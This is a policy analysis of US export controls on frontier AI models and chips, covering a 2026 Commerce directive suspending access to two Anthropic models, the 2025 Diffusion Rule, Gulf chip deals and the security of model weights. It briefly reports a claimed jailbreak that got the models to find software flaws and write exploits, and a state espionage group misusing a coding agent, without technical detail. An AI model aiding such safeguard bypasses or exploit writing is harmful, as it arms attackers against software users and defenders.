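On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it received a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent the letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff.

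Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models. The online law journal Just Security notes that earlier "is informed" letters typically concerned dealings with specific parties suspected of links to weapons of mass destruction, and it calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

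Commerce relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a milder account. It said the technique Anthropic had seen amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. This had turned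 up a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and Commerce published nothing outsiders could use to check its account. The order withheld very little if the company was right, since attackers could have got the same help elsewhere, but if the officials were right, Anthropic had made a serious attack tool available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find a general way around its safeguards eventually. It said it aimed to make such methods hard to develop and to catch people using them.

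Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so that evening it switched off both models for every customer but left its other models on. An online service may have a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. An American in Paris can look foreign, and a French engineer in Texas can look American. A foreign spy with a false identity would be even harder to recognise, so unless the company blocked everyone, the rule worked least well against the people it was most meant to stop.

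Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names were shared with officials.

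The second letter did not cover Fable 5, which came back with additional safeguards on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. In July Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved US institutions. The National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, so outsiders know the terms only from lawyers, reporters and Anthropic.

### The file, the service and the answer

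ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote, but it would not have helped him. It covered the weights file, which nobody was proposing to send to the public, and customers were using the models through a service.

Suppose a woman in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, whose weights are on a server in Virginia, and the server sends back an answer. She can use the model for as long as Anthropic allows it, but she cannot copy it, alter it or run it without the company watching. If Anthropic sent her the weights, she could do all three indefinitely.

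A model's answers raise a separate licensing question from its weights or access to them. Export law already covers some technical information about goods on the export control list, so an answer that explains how to make one of those goods could need a licence whether or not the model itself does. Developers who collect enough answers can also use them to help train a rival model, a technique called distillation.

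| What the foreigner gets | Can the developer take it back? | 2025 Diffusion Rule | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights file | No | Licence above the threshold, unless exempt | Licence |
| Use of a hosted model | Yes, by closing the account | No new restriction | Licence |
| A particular answer | No | No new restriction | No separate rule reported |

BIS deliberately left access open in 2025. It argued that people everywhere could still use the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces if it controlled where weights and clusters were located. However, a company that wants to answer customers in Asia quickly may store a copy of the weights there, and BIS accepted that US developers might need to do this. Under the 2025 rule, that copy would have been an export of weights even if customers saw only the model's answers.

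Controls on exporting weights and controls on access miss different cases. ECCN 4E091 would not have stopped the Chinese espionage group that misused Anthropic's coding agent, because the group never had the weights. A control on access could in principle have stopped it, if Anthropic had known who the users were. But closing accounts does not stop someone who has already stolen the weights.

### Is access an export?

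The legal case for the directive begins with the broad wording of the Export Control Reform Act, in which Congress defined technology as information, "in tangible or intangible form", necessary to develop, produce or use something. Because the definition includes intangible information, nothing physical has to cross a border. The military intelligence provision covers any item under US export control. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, accept that the models' reported capabilities gave officials a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign intelligence services.

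The same lawyers doubt much of the rest. Commerce had never before treated a model as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. The letter named no item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, yet Commerce used it to require a licence for a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian officer.

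The biggest obstacle is BIS's past advice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, provided the customer received no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes similar BIS advice that renting out computing power was not an export because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. By that reasoning, the woman in Toronto has received only an answer, unlike a foreign engineer who opens a controlled design file and sees the technology itself.

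Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power, and WilmerHale adds that BIS had lobbied for it. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, and an agency may want clearer authority even when it thinks it has enough.

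Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel and block the directive. It argued, in part, that the directive went beyond what Congress had authorised.

On the arguments made so far, the critics have the stronger case on ordinary access. The government's position would be easier to defend if it said it was controlling the dangerous answers, such as working attack code. Mayer Brown mentions a similar reading, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. But a licence for dangerous answers would not explain why a foreigner needed one to ask Fable 5 for harmless help, such as with a tax form.

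The November 2026 remote-access rule did not settle the matter. Under that rule, an exporter needs a licence for chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. Even this appears to stretch BIS's authority, according to WilmerHale, but the rule at least applies to goods that someone ships or transfers abroad. When a model runs in Virginia on chips that never left the United States, BIS has no such shipment or transfer to license.

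The legal weakness may not matter much in an emergency. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same evening, and the main restriction on Fable 5 ended within three weeks. A court can easily take longer than that to decide whether the government had the power to impose it.

### The allied complaint about a US "switch"

At the G7 summit that June, President Emmanuel Macron of France raised the subject over lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both the countries whose economies depend on American AI and the American companies, the National Law Review reports.

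France had particular reason to be surprised by the June directive, which had no list of allies. The 2025 rule had listed France as an ally, so French companies could have received even the weights of the most advanced models under its licence exception. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days, and they want allies to negotiate guarantees in advance.

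Allies had already complained about the 2025 rule, which left 17 of the European Union's 27 members off its list of trusted countries. A spokesman for the European Commission said the rule would have damaged American diplomacy by giving dozens of countries "second-tier status". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that it had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. But the rule at least made each country's status clear and gave companies four months to prepare.

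Depending less on American models is difficult. The National Law Review describes France's Mistral as the only developer outside the United States and China that observers consistently call near-frontier. Many national AI projects build on American or Chinese open models. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, for example, is based on Alibaba's Qwen. But in mid-2026, Chinese models already processed about 61 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. That figure covers only one service and is weak evidence of what governments use, but it suggests that changing suppliers is not hard for many customers.

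The more often Washington cuts off access to American models, the more reason allies have to use models it can't cut off. A letter like Lutnick's can't stop an ally from using Chinese weights it has downloaded and runs on its own computers. But Anthropic and other American companies can't monitor the people using that model as they monitor users of their own services, and such monitoring is the main protection against misuse that a hosted model offers.

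## Deciding where large training clusters may be built

The US government has more control over large training clusters than over downloaded weights, because most of the suitable chips fall under US export law. The 2025 Diffusion Rule was meant to use this control to determine which countries could host the clusters. The Trump administration dropped the rule and has instead decided this through negotiations, mostly in the Gulf.

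### What a host country can do

The power of courts and police over training runs and stored weights depends on where the company is based as well as where the machines are. Suppose an American cloud company runs 100,000 advanced chips in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. A judge in Virginia can order the company to stop a training run or delete stored weights, and can punish it in the United States if it refuses, but only Emirati police can enter the building. If an Emirati company owned the chips, the judge would have little to threaten it with.

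Inspection and seizure are useful mainly for controlling training. Inspectors can count chips and compare the site's power use with what the operator declared, and a government can end a training run by seizing the chips. Abroad, American officials can inspect sites or seize chips only if the host government agrees. Seizure does much less to control weights, because it cannot recover copies already made.

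The United States can also refuse to send a host any more chips. This too mainly limits training and does little to control weights. A cluster that gets no new chips falls behind as others build larger ones, but its existing chips keep working, and any model stored there can still be run. A cutoff also takes effect slowly, since the cluster may stay useful for years.

Finally, a host government could order the operator to hand over weights, lend the cluster to a ministry, or keep quiet about either. Training and stored weights are both exposed to such orders, but weights more so, because a ministry could keep using a copy of them indefinitely, even after it returned the cluster. In the UAE, the operator and the state are hard to tell apart. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al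 Nahyan, controls G42, the company leading the country's largest AI project.

All of this concerns third countries, since rules about location cannot stop China building at home with its own chips.

### How the 2025 rule would have rationed chips

BIS said it wanted companies to build the large clusters needed for the most advanced models in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. According to the law firm Covington, the rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and its 18 listed allies could buy chips almost freely. Macau and countries under arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country, including Brazil and Saudi Arabia, fell into a middle group whose buyers could get a limited supply of chips in several ways.

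King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) gives most of the limits in total processing performance (TPP). Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the limit for national operators as a number of H100 chips.

| Route for the middle group | Limit | In H100s | Used up the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
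| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| Approved national operator | About 5 billion TPP per company per country | 320,000 | No |
| Approved universal operator | 7 per cent of the company's computing power in any one country | Depends on the company | No |

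BIS would have approved ordinary licences by default until a country reached its allocation, and refused them after that. Chips that arrived before 2025 would not have counted towards the allocation. A government could have got up to double the allocation by promising to protect the chips in ways that the US government found adequate.

Companies that wanted large data centres could seek approval as one of two kinds of operator. A "national" operator could come from any country outside the embargoed group, but needed a separate approval for each country where it built. A "universal" operator had to come from the United States or a listed ally, and could build anywhere outside the embargoed group with one approval. Both had to accept security duties and account to BIS for their chips twice a year.

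Universal operators also had to keep at least three quarters of their computing power in the United States and the listed allies, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American operators had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would therefore have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 of those in India, for example.

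These limits allowed a country to host far more chips than its allocation, because the allocation applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted. A middle-group country could have filled its ordinary allocation of 50,000 H100s and also hosted one national operator with 320,000 and two universal operators with 70,000 each, for a total of 510,000, about ten times the allocation.

The limits on chips alone would not have kept frontier-scale training out of the middle group of countries either. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 29,000 H100s about a hundred days. A country that put its basic allocation of 50,000 in one cluster could finish the run in 58 days. Even a company that bought 1,700 chips each January under the small-order exception could finish it in about two and a half years.

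The rules also restricted training by approved operators more directly. Without BIS's permission, they could not train a model covered by the control on weights outside the United States and the listed allies, or train one for a customer from outside those countries. An operator in India could have used 70,000 H100s to answer customers' questions but not to train the next frontier model. This condition comes closest to what the argument for control requires. Officials would have had difficulty checking compliance, however, because a twice-yearly count of chips shows where the chips are but little about what they have been computing.

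### Bargains in the Gulf

In May 2025, the same week that President Trump visited the Gulf, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Buyers there still needed licences because BIS kept its older chip controls. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that these controls covered most countries in the Middle East. Washington had given up its published formula but could still refuse any large sale, which gave it bargaining power.

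The bigger bargain was with the UAE. The American and Emirati governments announced a 26-square-kilometre campus near Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of data centres. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Later export licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own.

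The dollar-for-dollar term keeps about half of the spending in the United States, much as the 2025 rule would have kept half of each American operator's chips there. But building data centres in the United States does not make the one in Abu Dhabi more secure. The promise to cut ties with China has more to do with security, although its value depends on whether anyone checks that it is kept.

Saudi Arabia's deals came in the same week. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, agreed with Humain that the two companies would invest up to $10 billion, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia, AMD ink Saudi AI deals as US eases export curbs*. That November, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, the US approved Humain's purchase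 of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Humain expected to need 400,000 over four years.

Other totals are larger. Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*, an Arabic business magazine article on Humain's first Nvidia shipment, mentions plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia units in three years, some of which would go to sites in the United States. It also describes an Amazon site in Riyadh with up to 150,000 chips and a facility of more than 500 megawatts for Elon Musk's xAI, intended partly for training its Grok models.

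### What the Gulf has so far

Much less computing capacity is running than these announcements suggest. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reported that the UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that the first advanced chips had arrived. Khazna, the data-centre company building the campus, said in August that two buildings of 100 megawatts each were enclosed and that it would hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported an official claim that 500 megawatts would open in 2026, but Khazna and Reuters both give 200. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found it unclear how far the first phase had got, and all later phases were still only planned.

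Even 200 megawatts can power a lot of computing. Humain expects to run about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips on 14 megawatts. At that ratio, the two Abu Dhabi buildings could run about 86,000 on their 200 megawatts. By Nvidia's published speeds, a B300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 in the number formats common in training, so the buildings could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. TPP is based on a chip's best-case speed, which makes a B300 equivalent to nearly four H100s. By that measure, the first 200 megawatts would roughly equal the most that the 2025 rule allowed one national operator in one country, and the full gigawatt would be about five times that limit.

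Saudi Arabia has working clusters, but they appear to be smaller. By September 2026 Humain was serving customers on Nvidia B300 and AMD systems inside the kingdom, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). In October Humain announced up to 84 megawatts more, or about 27,000 Nvidia chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer and that the larger part of the plan still depends on final agreements.

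EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) gives Humain's target for 2027 as 1.7 gigawatts. That is about twenty times the October order. The financing Humain signed in November covers chips for about 25 megawatts. The target may be sincere, but the money and chips so far are for much less capacity.

War has changed the plans for the Stargate UAE campus more than export policy has. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters' sources say the UAE now expects to spread the rest of the campus across the country and put some of it underground.

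The strikes matter little for non-proliferation in the narrow sense, because they do not give anyone a dangerous model, but the dispersal could matter more. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, as The National points out, so a network of scattered sites would suit serving customers better than training the largest models. Underground halls would also be harder for outsiders to watch. The first phase, however, is big enough for frontier training and is going ahead at the original site.

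### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 news reports described a draft that would have turned the Gulf approach into a general rule. It sorted purchases by size, counted in GB300s, Nvidia's name for B300 chips sold together with its own processor:

- Up to 1,000 chips, equal to about 3,800 H100s by TPP, would get quick approval.
- Above that, buyers would need Commerce's permission before they could even apply for a licence. They would have to disclose their business activities and might have to accept visits from American inspectors.
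- From 200,000 chips, or about 760,000 H100s, held by one company in one country, the buyer would also have to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give Washington security assurances.

Tom's Hardware reports that the requirements would have applied to the 18 allies as well. They would have ended the ranking of countries, since everyone would have had to ask for approval. A Japanese company that wanted 5,000 chips would have been worse off than under the 2025 rule, which set a quota for Gulf states. A Gulf state that wanted 300,000 chips would have had to negotiate for them instead.

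Tom's Hardware also suggests that making dollar-for-dollar investment a general condition would double the price of American chips. That overstates the cost, because the buyer would own the American investment and could profit from it. But a poorer government may not be able to afford the matching investment.

The draft's inspection requirement is the part most relevant to dangerous capabilities, because it would have given American officials access they otherwise lack to foreign buildings. The investment requirement serves industrial policy. Commerce confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalise the Middle East approach, but denied that it was returning to the Biden administration's rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". BIS took a different approach in November 2026, requiring licences for five more countries and for data centres that rent large amounts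 of computing power to Chinese companies.

### The argument over ceding markets

Opponents of strict limits say that a country that can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones and keep buying them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that the country with the largest "ecosystem" will win. Its example is CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers write for, which makes other companies' chips inconvenient to use. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of Britain's 2020 ban on Huawei's 5G equipment, when replacing the equipment already installed was going to cost $650 million and take seven years.

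High switching costs favour whoever sells first, and for now that is mostly the United States. Defenders of the 2025 rule could therefore accept everything in the Huawei story and conclude that Washington should set its conditions early. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one of the rule's purposes was to make other countries depend on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. The UAE's behaviour fits that reasoning, since it had the money to buy from anyone and agreed to give up AI ties with China to get Nvidia's chips. However, one rich buyer's choice in 2025 is weak evidence of what poorer buyers will do in 2028, and the United States will find it harder to impose its terms as Chinese production grows.

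Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks middle-group countries might form a bloc and take a "Third Way" instead of choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. That would be hard at the frontier while so many national AI projects build on American or Chinese models.

People who expect different kinds of race will weigh the lost sales differently. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the contest will be a marathon, decided by how widely each country's AI spreads, and criticises the view that it is a sprint to artificial general intelligence which somebody will win in a few years. Giving up a market in exchange for three years of control looks foolish in a marathon, but sensible if the most dangerous abilities will arrive within those three years and defenders can use the time.

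Lost sales also matter for safety. If Indonesia filled a data centre with Huawei chips, no American company would be running it, and the US government could not threaten to stop the next shipment. BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere may violate US export rules, but a government that bought them to escape American conditions is unlikely to help enforce those rules.

Many governments disliked the ranking of countries as much as the limits. Oracle (2025), which had a direct interest as a seller of cloud computing, complained that Switzerland and Poland were on the list of allies in a leaked draft but not in the final rule. French Guiana was on the final list because it is part of France. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, pointed out that the middle group included both Yemen and Singapore, which buys American F-35 fighters. Israel and Iceland were also in that group. The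 Diplomat (2025) warned that a two-tiered world order was very unlikely to work and might produce the opposite of what Washington intended.

These are good criticisms of this particular list but weaker criticisms of having a list at all, because the alternatives also sort countries. When the rule was withdrawn, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that controls on selected countries would push smuggling elsewhere. After Washington restricted exports to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. Carnegie expected further controls to move it again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America, until tired officials returned to something like three groups of countries. Eighteen months later, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries that already needed licences. This fits the pattern Carnegie described,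 though it is still well short of a worldwide system.

The objection that chip quotas do not track danger is harder to answer. A quota applies equally to a weather service and a weapons laboratory, and it becomes less restrictive as training becomes more efficient unless officials keep lowering it. Quotas are still a reasonable way to limit how many countries could train the next frontier model, but they do not stop a small group from running an existing one. The small-order exception alone allowed more than a hundred times the chips needed to hold a trillion-weight model.

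The Trump administration's main argument for exports is that they keep foreign clusters under American influence. When it dropped the 2025 rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The UAE's ambassador offered the assurance Washington wanted, saying, "We are not hedging." According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, several prominent technology firms had attacked the 2025 rule, while other AI companies had publicly supported it.

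The rule's defenders also believed that supplying computing power would bring influence. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND analysis (Heim, 2025), explains that the rule treated computing power as leverage over how AI spreads. Heim describes the rule as an attempt to keep the American lead, manage security risks and spread the benefits of AI at the same time, with providers from the United States and its listed allies in a leading role worldwide. The two camps differ over who should run the clusters. Under the 2025 rule, a middle-group country could get very large clusters most easily from companies subject to American or allied courts, whereas the leading company in Abu Dhabi answers to the host's national security adviser.

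The administration's claim is plausible for training as long as Washington is willing to refuse the next shipment of chips. That may be difficult, because the UAE's ambassador says his country has committed $1.4 trillion to the United States over the next decade, and a president who values that money will hesitate to punish a broken promise about chips. The claim is much weaker for weights. If a host government secretly copied a frontier model, Washington would have to discover the copying before it could respond, and cutting off chips would not get the file back.

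## Security conditions for weights and clusters held abroad

A host government could secretly copy model weights held in a foreign data centre, and police or soldiers could seize the servers. Outsiders could break in over the internet, and somebody could bribe or threaten an employee or tamper with equipment before it arrives. Moving the weights abroad makes some of these dangers much worse and hardly changes others.

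### What gets worse abroad

| Threat | Effect of keeping the weights abroad |
|---|---|
| Intruders over the network | Little change, apart from the extra copy |
| Bribed or coerced staff | Worse where another state can put pressure on employees |
| Tampered equipment | Slightly worse, with more local contractors involved |
| Physical seizure | Worse, because the company relies on foreign police and soldiers |
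| Orders under the host's law | A new threat, from Washington's point of view |

If an American company keeps one copy of a model in Virginia and another in Abu Dhabi, a hacker in a third country can reach both over the internet, and both run the same software with the same flaws. The Abu Dhabi copy adds risk mainly because it is a second copy, and a second copy in Ohio would also add risk. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get around an organisation's main defences.

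Tampering is a concern at every site. Factories in Asia make most advanced chips, so even servers in Virginia contain imported parts. At a foreign site, the local firms that install the cooling and repair the machines could also tamper with the hardware.

Employees can pose a greater security risk abroad. The company may struggle to check a local technician's past, and the technician's family may live where a hostile intelligence service can reach them. The risk depends heavily on the country, and an engineer in Canada is probably no easier to threaten than one in Texas.

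The Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf showed how close some of these sites are to a war. Troops who captured a working data centre might get both the weights and the chips.

The host government has less need of force because it can order local staff to hand over their passwords and keep quiet about it. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret, but it warns that protection is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. The US government could also give such orders to staff in Virginia. That would not count as a leak under US export controls, but an ally whose companies had stored weights there might consider it one.

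The main danger with a training cluster is that somebody else uses the chips, and encrypting the previous tenant's weights would not prevent that. Most of the measures below protect only the weights.

### RAND's five levels

RAND focused on weights because a thief who has them can run a model without paying to train it. It cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and an estimate that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize.

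The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior staff from frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacking unpatched software to a military takeover of the building. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere in the real world.

The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 on how feasible it would be for each of five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each class. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest. A developer therefore needs specific defences against those eight only at the top two levels.

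Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. In simplified form, the levels are:

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Security tools that an average technology company already has |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Standard good practice, applied thoroughly: prompt updates, strong log-ins, encrypted storage |
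| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few copies, all monitored; staff can use the weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Separate systems for the weights, tight limits on outgoing data, close checks on suppliers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Isolated networks and specially designed hardware |

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and RAND reports where the experts disagreed. They mostly agreed about hacking and about weaker attackers, but their opinions varied widely on break-ins, spies and suppliers, and on what the strongest states can do. These are largely the threats that storage abroad makes worse, so the scale is least reliable for the threats that matter most to a decision about foreign storage.

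SL5 is far above what companies normally prepare for. RAND cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. A state can also reuse its tools, so each further attack costs much less than developing the capability did.

### The level that companies have reached

Developers do not publicly state their security level, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expected AI companies to confine weights increasingly to data centres, but said that researchers sometimes still had them on their own hardware and laptops. Frontier model weights on a laptop in California can be less secure than weights in a guarded building in Abu Dhabi.

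When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3. By its own account, the measures included limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights.

Two months later, Barnett and colleagues, who assessed the technology as outsiders, did not think stronger protection was ready. They rated weight security "medium" in readiness, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. Making models run only on particular hardware would make a stolen file much less useful, but they rated this idea "low" because it lacked even working prototypes. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded that protecting weights against a superpower was implausible for the time being.

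Later work has made the top security level look harder to reach. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques developers use to improve their models. It identifies 44 ways to steal these techniques and proposes another set of five security levels. Some techniques are so compact that an employee could reveal one in a short conversation, or a visitor could read it off a screen. A rival with its own cluster might learn enough that way to train a comparable model without obtaining the weights. A foreign cluster used for training, with local engineers on site, therefore puts more at risk than one used only to answer customers' questions.

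The US standards agency, NIST, has also drafted guidance on AI data centres. The law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, reports that the draft calls for encryption, strict access controls, monitoring of model inputs and outputs, and sometimes complete physical separation from other networks. Private companies have to follow NIST guidance only if a law or contract requires it, so a data centre in Riyadh could otherwise ignore it.

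### What the 2025 rule demanded

The 2025 Diffusion Rule would have made security a condition of building large data centres abroad. BIS set out its terms for approved operators in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations.

Outside the United States and its listed allies, approved operators could store controlled weights only in a facility that a company from one of those countries owned or operated. An Emirati-owned building where an American company ran the servers could therefore have qualified. Operators could not store the weights in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries.

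A facility outside the listed allies also had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which contained most of the detailed security requirements. BIS (2025) gave operators until 15 January 2026 to meet them, eight months longer than they had for the rest of the rule.

Paragraph 14 covered buildings and general computer security. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard the US government sets for cloud services holding its unclassified data, plus nine specified extra controls. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol day and night, unless the site had a perimeter intrusion alarm with a response time of fifteen minutes. Operators also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and ways to detect and defeat tampering.

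Paragraph 15 required operators to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, and to log how people used the systems. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to work out the rate at which data legitimately needed to leave, then monitor the outflow and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers.

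Paragraph 18 required operators to vet everyone with unescorted access and to exclude anyone who was on a US sanctions list or had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for companies from those places needed extra checks for continuing ties. Each operator also had to run a programme to detect and manage threats from its own employees.

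Other paragraphs covered suppliers, owners and record-keeping:

- Operators had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from companies in arms-embargoed countries.
- BIS would check whether owners or managers were under the influence of Macau or those countries, including China.
- Shipments of chips needed a security plan and an inspection on arrival, and operators had to report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days.
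- Operators had to break down their twice-yearly chip counts by facility, keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits.

These conditions look closest to SL3 on RAND's scale. They addressed threats from insiders and restricted how anyone could copy the weights, but they allowed the servers to stay connected to customers, which the isolation at SL5 would make very difficult.

The security conditions were also much better suited to keeping out China than to restraining a host government. Paragraph 18 would have excluded a former Chinese intelligence officer, but not automatically a former officer of the host's own service. A separate condition barred the operator from having ties to military and military-intelligence users, which might have caught some companies close to the host state. No operator could promise that a government would obey the operator's anti-seizure procedures.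 BIS seems to have relied on diplomacy to restrain host governments. Before a company from outside the listed allies could become an approved national operator, its government had to reach an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke the company's status if either side ended that arrangement.

### What replaced the conditions

No operator had to meet the conditions in the three detailed paragraphs, because Commerce announced eight months before they were due to apply that it would not enforce the rule. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations checked in August 2026, still included the conditions. In November, BIS removed them along with the rest of the special authorisation for data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A general programme for trusted buyers remained in place.

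National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) likens BIS's conduct in the meantime to throwing out a toaster before buying another.

When Commerce approved chip sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it gave little detail. The widely known terms of these Gulf deals were matching investment in the United States and, for the UAE, a promise to cut AI ties with China. The security conditions may be as strict as those in the 2025 rule or much looser, and outsiders can't judge whether they would stop anyone from copying a model.

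The draft US export rule for AI hardware of March 2026 would at least have given American inspectors access to larger foreign sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft disappeared from the government's tracking system that month without explanation, and an official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage.

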